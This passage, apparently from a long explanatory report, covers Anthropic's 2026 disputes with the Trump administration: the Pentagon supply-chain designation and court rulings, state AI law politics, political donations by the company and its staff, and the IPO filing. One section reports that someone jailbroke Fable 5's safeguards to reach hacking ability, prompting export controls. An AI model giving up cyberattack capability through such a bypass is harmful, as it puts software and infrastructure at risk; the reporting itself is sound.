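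The ruling worried other technology suppliers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors are now less certain what counts as a supply chain risk. The concern is fair because AI companies commonly train their models to refuse some requests, and on Katsas's reasoning the Pentagon might treat such training as manipulation if it blocked work the Pentagon thought it had paid for. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

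### What Anthropic stood to lose

The Pentagon contract was a small part of Anthropic's business, worth at most about $100 million a year, or roughly 0.7% of its $14 billion in annualized revenue in February. By May annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the contract would have been about 0.2% of it.

The measures against other customers were much more dangerous. Anthropic told Lin that if all of them took effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from military contractors and related clients, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing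 to do with defense. The venture capital firm 1789 Capital, which has ties to Donald Trump Jr., abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Anthropic made these estimates while asking a court for help, and events after March did not test them because the injunction blocked the measures that threatened the most revenue. The dispute also brought Anthropic new customers. Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States on February 28, the day after the presidential directive. Some users deleted ChatGPT in protest when its maker, OpenAI, reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

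By the time of the April disclosure, the designation still in force threatened only Anthropic's Pentagon business, which the company could afford to lose. It had much more to fear from a reversal in California, which would have revived the ban on dealings with military contractors, or from new measures by an angry administration. It also had investors to consider, since it filed documents on June 1 for a proposed public share offering.

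### The position in December 2026

The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven, the targeting and intelligence system that Palantir runs for the military. It had already replaced them, having reached agreements by May 1 with xAI, Google and six other technology companies for AI on its classified networks.

In California, Lin's judgment permanently blocks the presidential directive, the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government's April appeal concerned only the preliminary injunction, and both sides had asked the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The Congressional Research Service's October 14 update mentioned no appeal against the August judgment, but the government's usual sixty-day deadline to file one had not yet passed.

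On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks one is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, but a split panel and a conflicting judgment in California improve Anthropic's chances.

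The court had not announced a decision on the request when Morse wrote on November 20. In mid-November, the two sides had not settled, and the Clearinghouse still listed the case as open. If Anthropic wins, the Pentagon could no longer use the designation to keep Claude out of other contractors' Pentagon work. But it would not have to take Claude back, and it could continue buying AI for its own use from companies that accept all lawful uses.

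## Had Anthropic's regulatory politics already angered the administration?

White House officials were attacking Anthropic over AI regulation by October 2025, four months before the company donated to Public First Action and the Pentagon threatened to call it a supply chain risk. They objected to its support for state AI laws, and the president's allies also complained about its hires and its leaders' ties to Democrats. But no official appears to have publicly mentioned the $20 million donation between its announcement in February and the April disclosure.

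### The fight over state AI laws

In 2025 the White House supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, a large package of the president's domestic policies. It argued that 50 different sets of state rules would cause chaos and slow innovation, according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that OpenAI and Google also wanted the moratorium.

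Anthropic called the moratorium "too blunt" because it would have stopped states from acting and set no federal rules instead. The House passed it, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025).

Anthropic then endorsed SB 53, a California bill that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety protocols. It was the only major AI lab to endorse the bill, according to Nolan (2025) in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

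Both sides said they would prefer a single national standard, but they mainly disagreed about what should happen until Congress passed one. Anthropic wanted states to remain free to act, because if Congress blocked state laws first, companies that dislike regulation would have little reason to accept a federal law. The White House worried that if states could legislate in the meantime, a few large ones might end up setting the rules for the whole country.

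### Sacks's charge and Amodei's reply

On October 13, 2025, Anthropic's cofounder and head of policy, Jack Clark, shared an essay arguing that too many people pretend AI cannot threaten humanity. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

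Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks meant that a rich company has a selfish reason to ask for rules that it can afford to follow but that would ruin a small competitor. He and JD Vance both distrusted this kind of lobbying before they took office. *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks made much the same argument about leading AI labs on his podcast in 2023. Vance, then a senator, warned in July 2024 that premature regulation would entrench the incumbents.

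The charge does not fit SB 53 well. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic says it proposed an early version of that exemption. Anthropic could still benefit from a law that makes its rivals publish what it already publishes, but that is much milder than shutting out startups. It is also unlikely that one company caused the "frenzy", since dozens of states had introduced hundreds of AI proposals, according to Space War.

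Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, made a better argument when he accused AI safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". Most leading American labs have their headquarters there, so a California law about their models affects everyone who uses them, even with the exemption for small companies.

Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei (2025) replied at greater length a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He listed Anthropic's work for the Pentagon, its offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1, and an energy summit he had attended with Trump. He wrote that Anthropic had opposed "a single proposed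 amendment" in the One Big Beautiful Bill, and pointed out that nearly every Republican senator had voted against it too.

Amodei also cited Anthropic's praise for Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Anthropic had welcomed the plan's support for new data centres and safety testing, but said strict export controls and transparency standards were still "crucial next steps".

Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) interpreted Amodei's statement as an attempt to show that Anthropic was aligned with the White House. Sacks denied that he was targeting the company. When Bloomberg suggested that his criticism had led to federal scrutiny of Anthropic, he replied that "nothing could be further from the truth" and noted that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use. He argued that Anthropic had chosen to present itself as an enemy of the administration.

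### Hires, donors and a deleted post

Other complaints were about the politics of people tied to Anthropic. Around September 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* added up political donations by Anthropic's chief executive, board members and investors. Most of the large sums it lists came from backers such as Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, who gave $38 million to a super PAC supporting Kamala Harris. Amodei had given about $214,000 to Democrats. He had also endorsed Harris and, in a Facebook post he later deleted, compared Trump to a "feudal warlord".

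A former Trump official, whom the newspaper did not name, called Anthropic "a safe haven for Biden officials". Kahn names three: Ben Buchanan, who helped design Biden's export controls on AI technology; Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the US AI Safety Institute; and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council. Amodei answered that Anthropic, like every large AI company, hires from both parties, and that its advisory council included senior former Trump officials.

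Anthropic was also paying lobbying firms, including two that Republicans had founded. Its lobbying spending rose from $180,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to $1.1 million in the last quarter of 2025.

Democratic ties alone do not explain the hostility. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had donated heavily to Democrats and once compared Trump to Hitler, but he praised Trump after the president announced Stargate, an AI venture. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, became the largest donor to Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc. Anthropic kept criticising policies it disliked. Kahn argues that the conflict was mainly about Anthropic's refusal to flatter the president. The evidence for this is good, although even a polite company can expect some criticism from the president's staff if it lobbies against his policies.

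These grievances may have cost Anthropic an investment before it made the gift. NeoFeed, a Brazilian business site, reports that 1789 Capital, an investment firm with ties to Donald Trump Jr., turned Anthropic down before the company closed its funding round in early February 2026. The firm's reasons were Anthropic's criticism of Trump, its former Biden officials and its support for AI regulation. If NeoFeed's timeline is right, the refusal came before both the gift and the supply chain risk designation, so neither can explain it.

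### The order of December 2025

Amodei went to Washington on December 4, 2025, to meet administration officials and senators from both parties. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) describes the trip as an effort to repair relations with the White House. A week later, Trump signed an executive order against the kind of state laws Anthropic had defended.

According to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025), a draft of the order leaked on November 20, and the administration apparently set it aside while Congress again failed to pass a moratorium.

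An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) relies on indirect pressure:

- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary must publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states on the list lose access to some federal broadband money.
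- Two federal commissions must consider whether existing or new federal rules override certain state laws.
- White House advisers must draft a bill for Congress that pre-empts conflicting state laws.

The order gives three reasons for this: 50 sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for startups; some states may force developers to build "ideological bias" into their models; and some states regulate business outside their own borders. The first and third are serious arguments, and plenty of people who want strict AI rules would prefer one federal law to 50 state laws.

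The order directs the commerce secretary to look for laws that compel AI developers to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. It does not mention Anthropic or SB 53, but SB 53 is a disclosure law, so it was an obvious candidate for review.

Two months later, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that opposed pre-empting state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards, so it was now helping to pay for a campaign against a policy the president had signed. The conflict was only partial, since the order exempts state child safety laws from the proposed bill, and Public First Action's first advertisement praised a Republican senator's work on protecting children online. But in September the former official in the Washington Examiner had already accused Anthropic of "actively campaigning against this administration's policies" while it sought government contracts, and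 the donation was a much stronger example of that than any available at the time.

### What officials said about the gift

I would have expected somebody in the administration to use that example. Axios and Birnbaum both covered the gift the day Anthropic announced it, and neither story includes a White House comment. Space War's article about the two rival networks quotes Sacks's "regulatory capture" line, but that dates from the previous October.

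In early March, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, talked about the break with Anthropic on *All-In*, the podcast that Sacks had used to criticise AI labs. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael traced the break to the January raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, after which Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used its AI.

Amodei apparently did not blame the gift to Public First Action either. In his leaked March message, he wrote that one of the "real reasons" the administration disliked Anthropic was that it had not donated to Trump, while OpenAI and Brockman had "donated a lot". He later apologised for the message's tone.

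The closest thing to a political response came at the end of March, when Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, launched a pro-Trump nonprofit called Innovation Council Action with a claimed $100 million. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reports that Sacks welcomed the group and expected it to do a lot for Trump's AI agenda. Axios reported in April that the group planned to score members of Congress on their support for that agenda and use the scores to decide whom to back.

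The reported motive is broader than retaliation for Anthropic's gift. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* says Trump's allies were annoyed that AI companies and executives were not spending their political money exclusively on his agenda. That complaint applies at least as well to Leading the Future, which supported candidates from both parties. After that network launched in 2025 without consulting the White House, an official told NBC News that its donors should be careful about angering the president's circle.

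The White House was therefore willing to threaten donors to an AI group it disliked, which makes its silence about Anthropic's donation more significant. The silence has several possible explanations. The first advertisements had supported two Republicans, so the gift was hard to portray as a Democratic project. The Pentagon dispute reached a crisis about two weeks later and gave officials a more serious accusation to make. They may also have complained privately, or decided that attacking a donation to a group that wanted AI safeguards would be unpopular.

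There is no public sign that the gift had caused political fallout that Anthropic needed to contain in April. Anthropic could still have feared some, especially after Transformer asked whether the gift was legal.

### The White House meeting in April

On April 17, days after Transformer published its report, Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. They discussed Mythos, the model with unusual hacking ability that Anthropic had announced ten days earlier. Wiles wanted to sound out Amodei about the model, according to an Associated Press report published before the meeting, Boak and O'Brien's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026).

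A Trump adviser gave a less formal explanation in Axios' *Scoop: Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026): "Everyone's complaining. There's all this drama." Axios reported that the two sides kept the Pentagon dispute out of the talks.

The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive" and said it would hold similar ones with other AI companies. Anthropic said the meeting covered cybersecurity, AI safety and America's lead in AI, according to Arab News' *White House and Anthropic CEO discuss working together*. The president either was not closely involved or did not want to seem so. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026) reports that he said "I have no idea" when asked about the meeting.

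The thaw did not reach the Pentagon. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, called Amodei "an ideological lunatic" at a congressional hearing the same month.

Mythos also changed the administration's views on regulation. By early May, the White House was preparing to become a "gatekeeper" for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The order Trump signed on June 2 was milder, asking companies to give the government early access to their models voluntarily. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that he had cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

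### The June export controls

On June 9, a week after that order, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, it released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. Someone then found a jailbreak, a way around safeguards, that gave Fable's users access to some of the hacking ability Anthropic had tried to block.

The administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Amodei refused, and Bessent told him he was making "a bad decision", according to a Politico story that Kahn cites. The Congressional Research Service reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic turned both models off for all customers, presumably because it could not quickly check their nationality.

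Anthropic argued that the jailbreak exposed only part of the underlying model's ability and did not defeat all of Fable's safeguards. More than 100 independent cybersecurity experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that other available models could already do what the jailbreak allowed, and that defenders needed tools that find flaws in software.

The government's position was also reasonable. Anthropic had withheld the first version of Mythos from the public because it considered the model dangerous, and officials had only days to judge a weakness in its successor's safeguards. Some analysts thought the controls were meant to keep Mythos from the Chinese government. An administration official told Politico that a company that warns its product might destroy the world should expect the government to get involved. The official also called Anthropic's leaders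 "politically naive".

Politics affected how the two sides treated each other. Unnamed officials said Amodei had been hard to reach, and Anthropic answered that he was on the phone within 75 minutes of the White House's call. Budowich mocked the company on X for choosing an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who listed her pronouns and wore a hat supporting Democrats in her profile photo. None of this proves that the controls were a punishment, and Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. Later that month, the government asked OpenAI to hold back the wide release of its GPT-5.6 model, and OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, agreed.

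Anthropic sent staff to Washington to settle the matter, Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic flies staff to D.C. to clean up White House fight* (2026) reported on June 14. Amodei stepped back after the first calls. Technical staff met the government's cybersecurity officials and worked with them on a shared way to judge how dangerous a jailbreak is. Cofounder Tom Brown and head of policy Sarah Heck, who served on the National Security Council in Trump's first term, led the negotiations with the White House.

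By then, Anthropic had hired Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with good connections to Trump's circle, and several more Republicans. Brendan Steinhauser, a conservative who lobbies for AI regulation, told Kahn that the company had probably underestimated the importance of relationships and money in Washington. He also thought that making further concessions might alienate its employees and some of its customers.

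The Commerce Department relaxed the controls on Mythos on June 26 and lifted those on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them.

### The September accord

On September 29, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX in signing a voluntary safety accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-member board to oversee AI safety (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026).

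TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) names Amodei among the executives who met the president that day. A year earlier, the White House had left him out of a dinner for the heads of other large technology companies. The invitation is evidence of better relations, although it would have been awkward to announce a safety accord for the most advanced AI without one of the companies that build it.

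*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Since it opposed the moratorium, Anthropic had been asking Congress to go further and require transparency by law. But a company can sign a voluntary promise and still lobby for a law, so the accord did not require Anthropic to change its position or stop funding people who shared it. The accord also did not end the Pentagon dispute, which Anthropic kept fighting in court.

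## How did Anthropic and its leaders spend on politics after the disclosure?

Anthropic and its leaders continued to spend on politics after April. The company gave Public First Action a second $20 million on the same restricted terms, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that could spend it on campaigns. A new committee funded by employees gave almost equally to Republicans and Democrats. Tom Brown, a cofounder whose few earlier donations had gone to Democrats, began giving to Republicans.

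### AnthroPAC

Anthropic registered AnthroPAC on April 3, ten to twelve days before Transformer reported the restriction. The committee collects voluntary contributions from employees and, unlike a super PAC, can give money directly to campaigns.

Employees may each give Anthropic's PAC up to $5,000 per year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties* gives the limit as $5,000 per candidate, which seems to confuse what employees may give the committee with what the committee may give a campaign. The top donors listed in Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026) all gave exactly $5,000, which is consistent with Bloomberg Government's account.

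A bipartisan board oversees AnthroPAC, and the Washington Examiner notes that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have similar committees. Creating the PAC was still a confident step for a company with two undecided lawsuits against the government.

AnthroPAC had raised $403,937 by October 14. Transformer lists $198,250 in gifts to 81 candidates for Congress, with $104,000 going to 43 Republicans and $94,250 to 38 Democrats. The committee also gave $15,000 to each of the four party organisations that run House and Senate campaigns, and $63,500 to other political committees. The post-election reports due on December 3 should show any gifts it made in the last weeks of the campaign.

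AnthroPAC gave each candidate about $2,450 on average, far too little to decide a race. Companies make gifts of this size mainly to stay on good terms with people in office, and nearly all of AnthroPAC's recipients already sat in Congress. They include the senior Republican and senior Democrat on both intelligence committees and on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Anthropic has reason to want good relations with these members because it wants AI legislation and is arguing with the Pentagon about national security.

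AnthroPAC gave nothing to Alex Bores, Scott Wiener or Manny Rutinel, three Democratic candidates for Congress who had support from the Public First network and personal donations from many Anthropic employees. None of the three was a sitting member of Congress. So the committee was not a second source of money for the network's campaigns, although it did give small sums to two Republicans the network had backed, Pete Ricketts and Kevin Hern.

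On June 29, AnthroPAC gave $15,000 to the House Republicans' campaign organisation and $20,000 to four groups that support Democrats. It gave to the House Democrats' campaign organisation almost three months later. The administration lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models on June 30, but the larger total for Democratic groups is a reason to doubt that the Republican donation was connected to that decision. AnthroPAC is the clearest example of Anthropic and its people approaching both parties after April.

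### Amodei's $1 million and the employees' gifts

Amodei gave $1 million to the super PAC Public First on May 4, about three weeks after his company had told Transformer that its own money could not influence federal elections. Five other employees gave to the same super PAC in June. Public First's report to the FEC, which covers April through June, lists these gifts from people who work at Anthropic:

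| Donor | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | May 4 | $1,000,000 |
| Peter Lofgren | June 8 | $999,900 |
| Jan Leike | June 8 | $400,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | June 10 | $250,000 |
| Shauna Kravec | June 11 | $500,000 |
| Adam Jermyn | June 22 | $5,000 |
| Total | | $3,154,900 |

Without Amodei, the total is $2,154,900. *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026), an automated comparison of the coverage by The Stochastic Parrot, found that press accounts of that figure range from $1.26 million to $2.2 million. Most of the differences are harmless. The Washington Examiner correctly wrote that five employees gave "more than $2 million", and $2.2 million is the correct sum rounded up. The Stochastic Parrot's own total of $2,149,900 leaves out Jermyn's $5,000 because the site looked only at the 40 largest gifts by Anthropic employees.

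The $1.26 million figure, which The Stochastic Parrot attributes to a story relayed from Bloomberg, is wrong. Public First's report lists eight itemised donations over three pages. The donations on the first and third pages, excluding Amodei's, add up to $1,259,900, so whoever calculated the figure may have missed the middle page, which lists Leike, Kravec and Joseph. If so, the figure also wrongly includes gifts from an OpenAI employee and a Google DeepMind employee. The match could be a coincidence, but there is no other obvious way to get that number from the filing.

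The Examiner wrongly reported that Public First had received $5,000 "from Anthropic rival OpenAI". The money came from Dillon Bowen, who works at OpenAI.

People at Anthropic gave more than 92% of what Public First raised that quarter. The super PAC bought no advertisements itself and sent $3.3 million in four payments to Jobs and Democracy, the network's Democratic super PAC. Public First had started April with about $446,000 and received no large donation except Amodei's until June 8, but it had sent Jobs and Democracy $1.3 million by June 3. At least $850,000 of that must therefore have been Amodei's money. That money very probably helped pay for the campaign for Bores, on whom Jobs and Democracy spent most of its budget before the New York primary in late June.

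Amodei gave to Public First, which works with both parties, rather than to a Democratic committee, and Public First's managers decided where to send the money. But he could hardly have been surprised that it ended up in the Bores race, because the two networks had been fighting over that seat since February.

### How personal money differs from the company's

The contractor ban applies to Anthropic but not to its executives or staff, so Amodei could give any amount of his own money to a super PAC, though Anthropic could not lawfully reimburse him. Public First could use his donation for express advocacy, including attacks on a candidate, which the restriction on Anthropic's gifts forbids.

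The super PAC's report also shows where the money from the personal gifts went, while Public First Action does not have to publish a similar account of Anthropic's $40 million.

| Route | Whose money | Limit on the donor | Can it support a candidate? | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts to Public First Action | Anthropic's | None | No | $40 million |
| Gifts to the super PAC Public First | Individuals' | None | Yes, through advertisements | $3.15 million |
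| Gifts to seven candidates whom Transformer tracks | Individuals' | $3,500 per election | Yes, directly | About $780,000 |
| AnthroPAC | Employees' | $5,000 a year | Yes, directly | $403,937 |

Transformer counts $5.29 million in personal donations by Anthropic employees to AI-related political groups and campaigns, including most of AnthroPAC's money. The company's two gifts total more than seven times that amount. Most of the political money connected to Anthropic therefore came with a ban on election use, but the employees' donations were large enough to make them some of the network's most important named donors.

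The legal difference probably matters less to a congressman whose opponent is supported with money from Anthropic's chief executive, even if it came from a personal account. If Anthropic had wanted the public to stop associating it with election spending, it would have wanted Amodei to stay out of the midterms too. His donation is the strongest evidence against a retreat, although he made it as an individual and the company may have had no say in it.

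Employees' other donations were more partisan than AnthroPAC's. All seven candidates in Transformer's count are Democrats. Bores received $263,000, Wiener about $202,000 and Rutinel about $192,000. One researcher, Daniel Ziegler, gave $790,000 to another committee, Dream NYC. Exceptions included Leike's gifts of $100,000 each to the network's Republican and Democratic super PACs. Transformer tracks only selected recipients, so its count leaves out many donations to both parties.

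*OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) describes Anthropic's workers and executives as "walking in lockstep", and its contrast with OpenAI is fair. The largest donors among OpenAI's staff gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, while the company's president, Greg Brockman, was paying to defeat him. Anthropic's employees and chief executive supported the same side, but this doesn't mean anyone coordinated them. People who worry about AI risk often choose to work at Anthropic, and they would probably support Bores wherever they worked.

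Employees also gave more than $64,000 to state candidates and committees in Massachusetts while lawmakers there were considering AI safety rules, according to *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026).

### The second $20 million

Anthropic announced its second gift to Public First Action on July 21, citing the progress of its own models as the main reason. Earlier in the year, Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic argued that in the wrong hands such a model could threaten hospitals and the energy grid, and that governments needed to start preparing because building the necessary capacity would take time.

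It also asked for more than it had in February. Transparency rules had headed the February list, but in July Anthropic wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient". It now wanted governments to be able to:

- check companies' claims about safety;
- impose civil penalties on companies that do not follow safe practices;
- slow or block the release of a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe.

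Developers of such models would have to test them, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and keep their systems secure. Anthropic also extended its earlier position on chip exports, asking for tighter controls on chipmaking machines and for action against "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's.

Less than six weeks after the June export controls in effect blocked two of its models, and three weeks after the government lifted the last of those controls, Anthropic asked Congress and the states for a formal government power to block models. Anthropic might have concluded from the controls that officials already had too much power over AI companies. That view is compatible with its request, because a law with defined tests and penalties would give a company more warning than a sudden order. But the timing was awkward, and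 a company trying to avoid conflict with regulators could have waited.

The July post was softer on federal pre-emption. It praised new state transparency laws but did not repeat Anthropic's February objection to pre-emption. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid the subject on which it and the White House disagreed most openly, or it may have thought a short announcement did not need to cover everything. The post referred readers to a longer policy proposal, Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework.

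This time Anthropic stated the restriction in the first paragraph, without waiting for a reporter to ask, and applied it to both gifts. The restriction was also more inconvenient for the network by then, because the three super PACs had only about $1.8 million left between them at the end of June, according to the Washington Examiner, while Leading the Future had $31 million. A donor who mainly wanted to win elections would have had reason to fund the super PACs. Anthropic doubled its support for the nonprofit but gave the super PACs nothing they could use directly, though its gift raised the limit on how much of other donors' money the nonprofit could send them.

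Axios discussed the gift in the context of the midterms and noted that policy advocacy and election spending were both increasing as voters paid more attention to AI. The gift is best described as continued engagement, since Anthropic supported the same group, now properly explained the terms, and asked for stricter laws than before.

The company also increased its direct lobbying. It reported spending $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $1.97 million in the second in its official filings, up from $1.1 million in the last quarter of 2025. The Stochastic Parrot puts the second-quarter total at $2.89 million by adding the reports of outside lobbying firms, but that may count some money twice, because a company's own figure normally includes what it pays those firms.

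### Tom Brown's gifts to Republicans

Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, found only three federal donations by Brown before 2026, all to candidates running as Democrats: $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016, $250 to a House candidate in Virginia in 2021 and $2,900 to one in Oregon in 2022.

In 2026 Brown gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC that supports Republican Senate candidates. Shultz also found donations of $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee and $25,000 to Project Red TX, which recruits Republicans for local offices in Texas. It is less certain that Brown made the Texas donation. The donor has Brown's name and middle initial, works at Anthropic and lives in San Francisco, but gave his occupation as "engineer", while Brown usually lists a more senior title.

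Brown's wife, Michelle Valentine, began donating to Republicans in April, with more than half a dozen gifts at the legal maximum. Shultz found no earlier federal donations by her. He also cites a Wall Street Journal profile in which people familiar with the couple said the two had privately called themselves allies of the Republican Party and wanted to build relationships in Washington, where they had bought a house.

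Shultz considers all this a conveniently timed "rebrand". The timing supports his view. The couple began giving to Republicans while Anthropic was in court against the administration, and Brown then became one of the company's main negotiators with the White House. Alternatively, Brown's views may have changed, as those of many wealthy people in technology did after 2016. Three small donations, the first ten years old, are poor evidence of what he believed in 2025. Both explanations can be true, because a company that needed someone to talk to Republicans would naturally choose a founder who sympathised with them.

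The Blackburn donation is harder to explain as an attempt to win an election. Her campaign received it on September 7, a month after she had won the Republican nomination, when she was almost certain to become governor. Other Anthropic executives and employees had given to her during the competitive primary, all in a single week in late June, which Shultz thinks implies coordination or a fundraising event. Public First Action had also praised her Senate bills in its first advertisement.

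None of the recipients Shultz names is one of Trump's own committees. In his leaked March message, Amodei had written that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because the company had not donated to the president. Brown's gifts went instead to the president's party, which Anthropic had neglected, and made the company look less tied to the Democrats without giving money to Trump. Together with Amodei's gift, they give Anthropic's founders some standing in both parties, but nothing on record shows that the two men planned it that way.

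### Advising the 2028 presidential candidates

In October, Anthropic advertised for someone to "build and run" a programme to brief 2028 presidential candidates. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic launching 'presidential engagement' effort ahead of 2028 election*, reports that the new employee would identify likely candidates in both parties, offer them and their advisers AI policy education "on equal terms", and prepare Anthropic's executives to meet them. The programme would continue through the party conventions and the transition to a new administration. The same team would help set the company's political strategy and run its political funding.

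Bruce Freed, the president of the Center for Political Accountability, told Forlini that companies usually deal with presidential campaigns through their government affairs staff and that he had not seen such a formal arrangement. He believed its purpose was "shaping or staving off" regulation. Anthropic certainly wants to shape regulation, but "staving off" is hard to reconcile with its recent request for civil penalties and a power to block its products, unless one thinks it asks for such laws because it expects to write them. Katie Harbath, who runs the advisory firm Anchor Change, thought Anthropic simply wants to know whoever will be in the White House in 2029.

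Harbath's explanation fits the company's recent experience. Anthropic had few allies in the administration when the Pentagon dispute began, and it spent much of 2026 trying to win some. Starting to work with both parties two years before the election is a way to avoid repeating that. Promising equal terms is also legally prudent, because a campaign that received valuable advice for free when its rivals did not might have accepted an illegal corporate contribution.

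The same team manages Anthropic's political funding and briefs candidates on AI policy. This is a problem because candidates may reasonably wonder whether the briefings and the funding are connected, even if the company's own money cannot go to campaigns.

### What Anthropic told investors

At the same time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, Forlini reports. A company must first file a registration statement, called an S-1, that describes the main risks to its business. In its S-1, Anthropic warns of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" because of its views on AI safety, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

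Anthropic's IPO filing does not name Trump or his administration, but it has a passage about the company being "disproportionately or selectively targeted", and Axios thought "the subtext is clear" (quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing*, 2026). The risk factors also cover the Pentagon and Amodei's reputation, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) reports that the filing also warns that the government's attitude could damage relations with customers, and notes that companies, especially government contractors, routinely warn investors about changes in policy.

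That caveat matters because shareholders can sue over a risk that a company failed to mention, so lawyers list every risk they can think of. But Anthropic had real events to describe, and it had less room to adjust its account here than elsewhere. In March, it had reassured customers about the designation while warning a court of heavy losses. Investors could hold the company liable for misleading them by either understating or overstating the risk.

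The headlines about the filing were about Anthropic's safety views and its troubles with the government, not its political spending. Securities rules do not specifically require companies to list political donations, and $40 million is less than a tenth of one percent of the $47 billion in annualized revenue that Anthropic had passed by May. The political positions behind the donations are a much larger risk to shareholders than the amount donated.

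Anthropic's relations with President Trump had improved by October 26, when reporters described the filing. Amodei had signed the September accord at the White House, and Trump had said he liked Amodei, according to Shultz. Anthropic still warned investors that it might remain a target, and Axios reported that the company had "no plans of changing its behavior".

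## How did the press interpret the disclosure?

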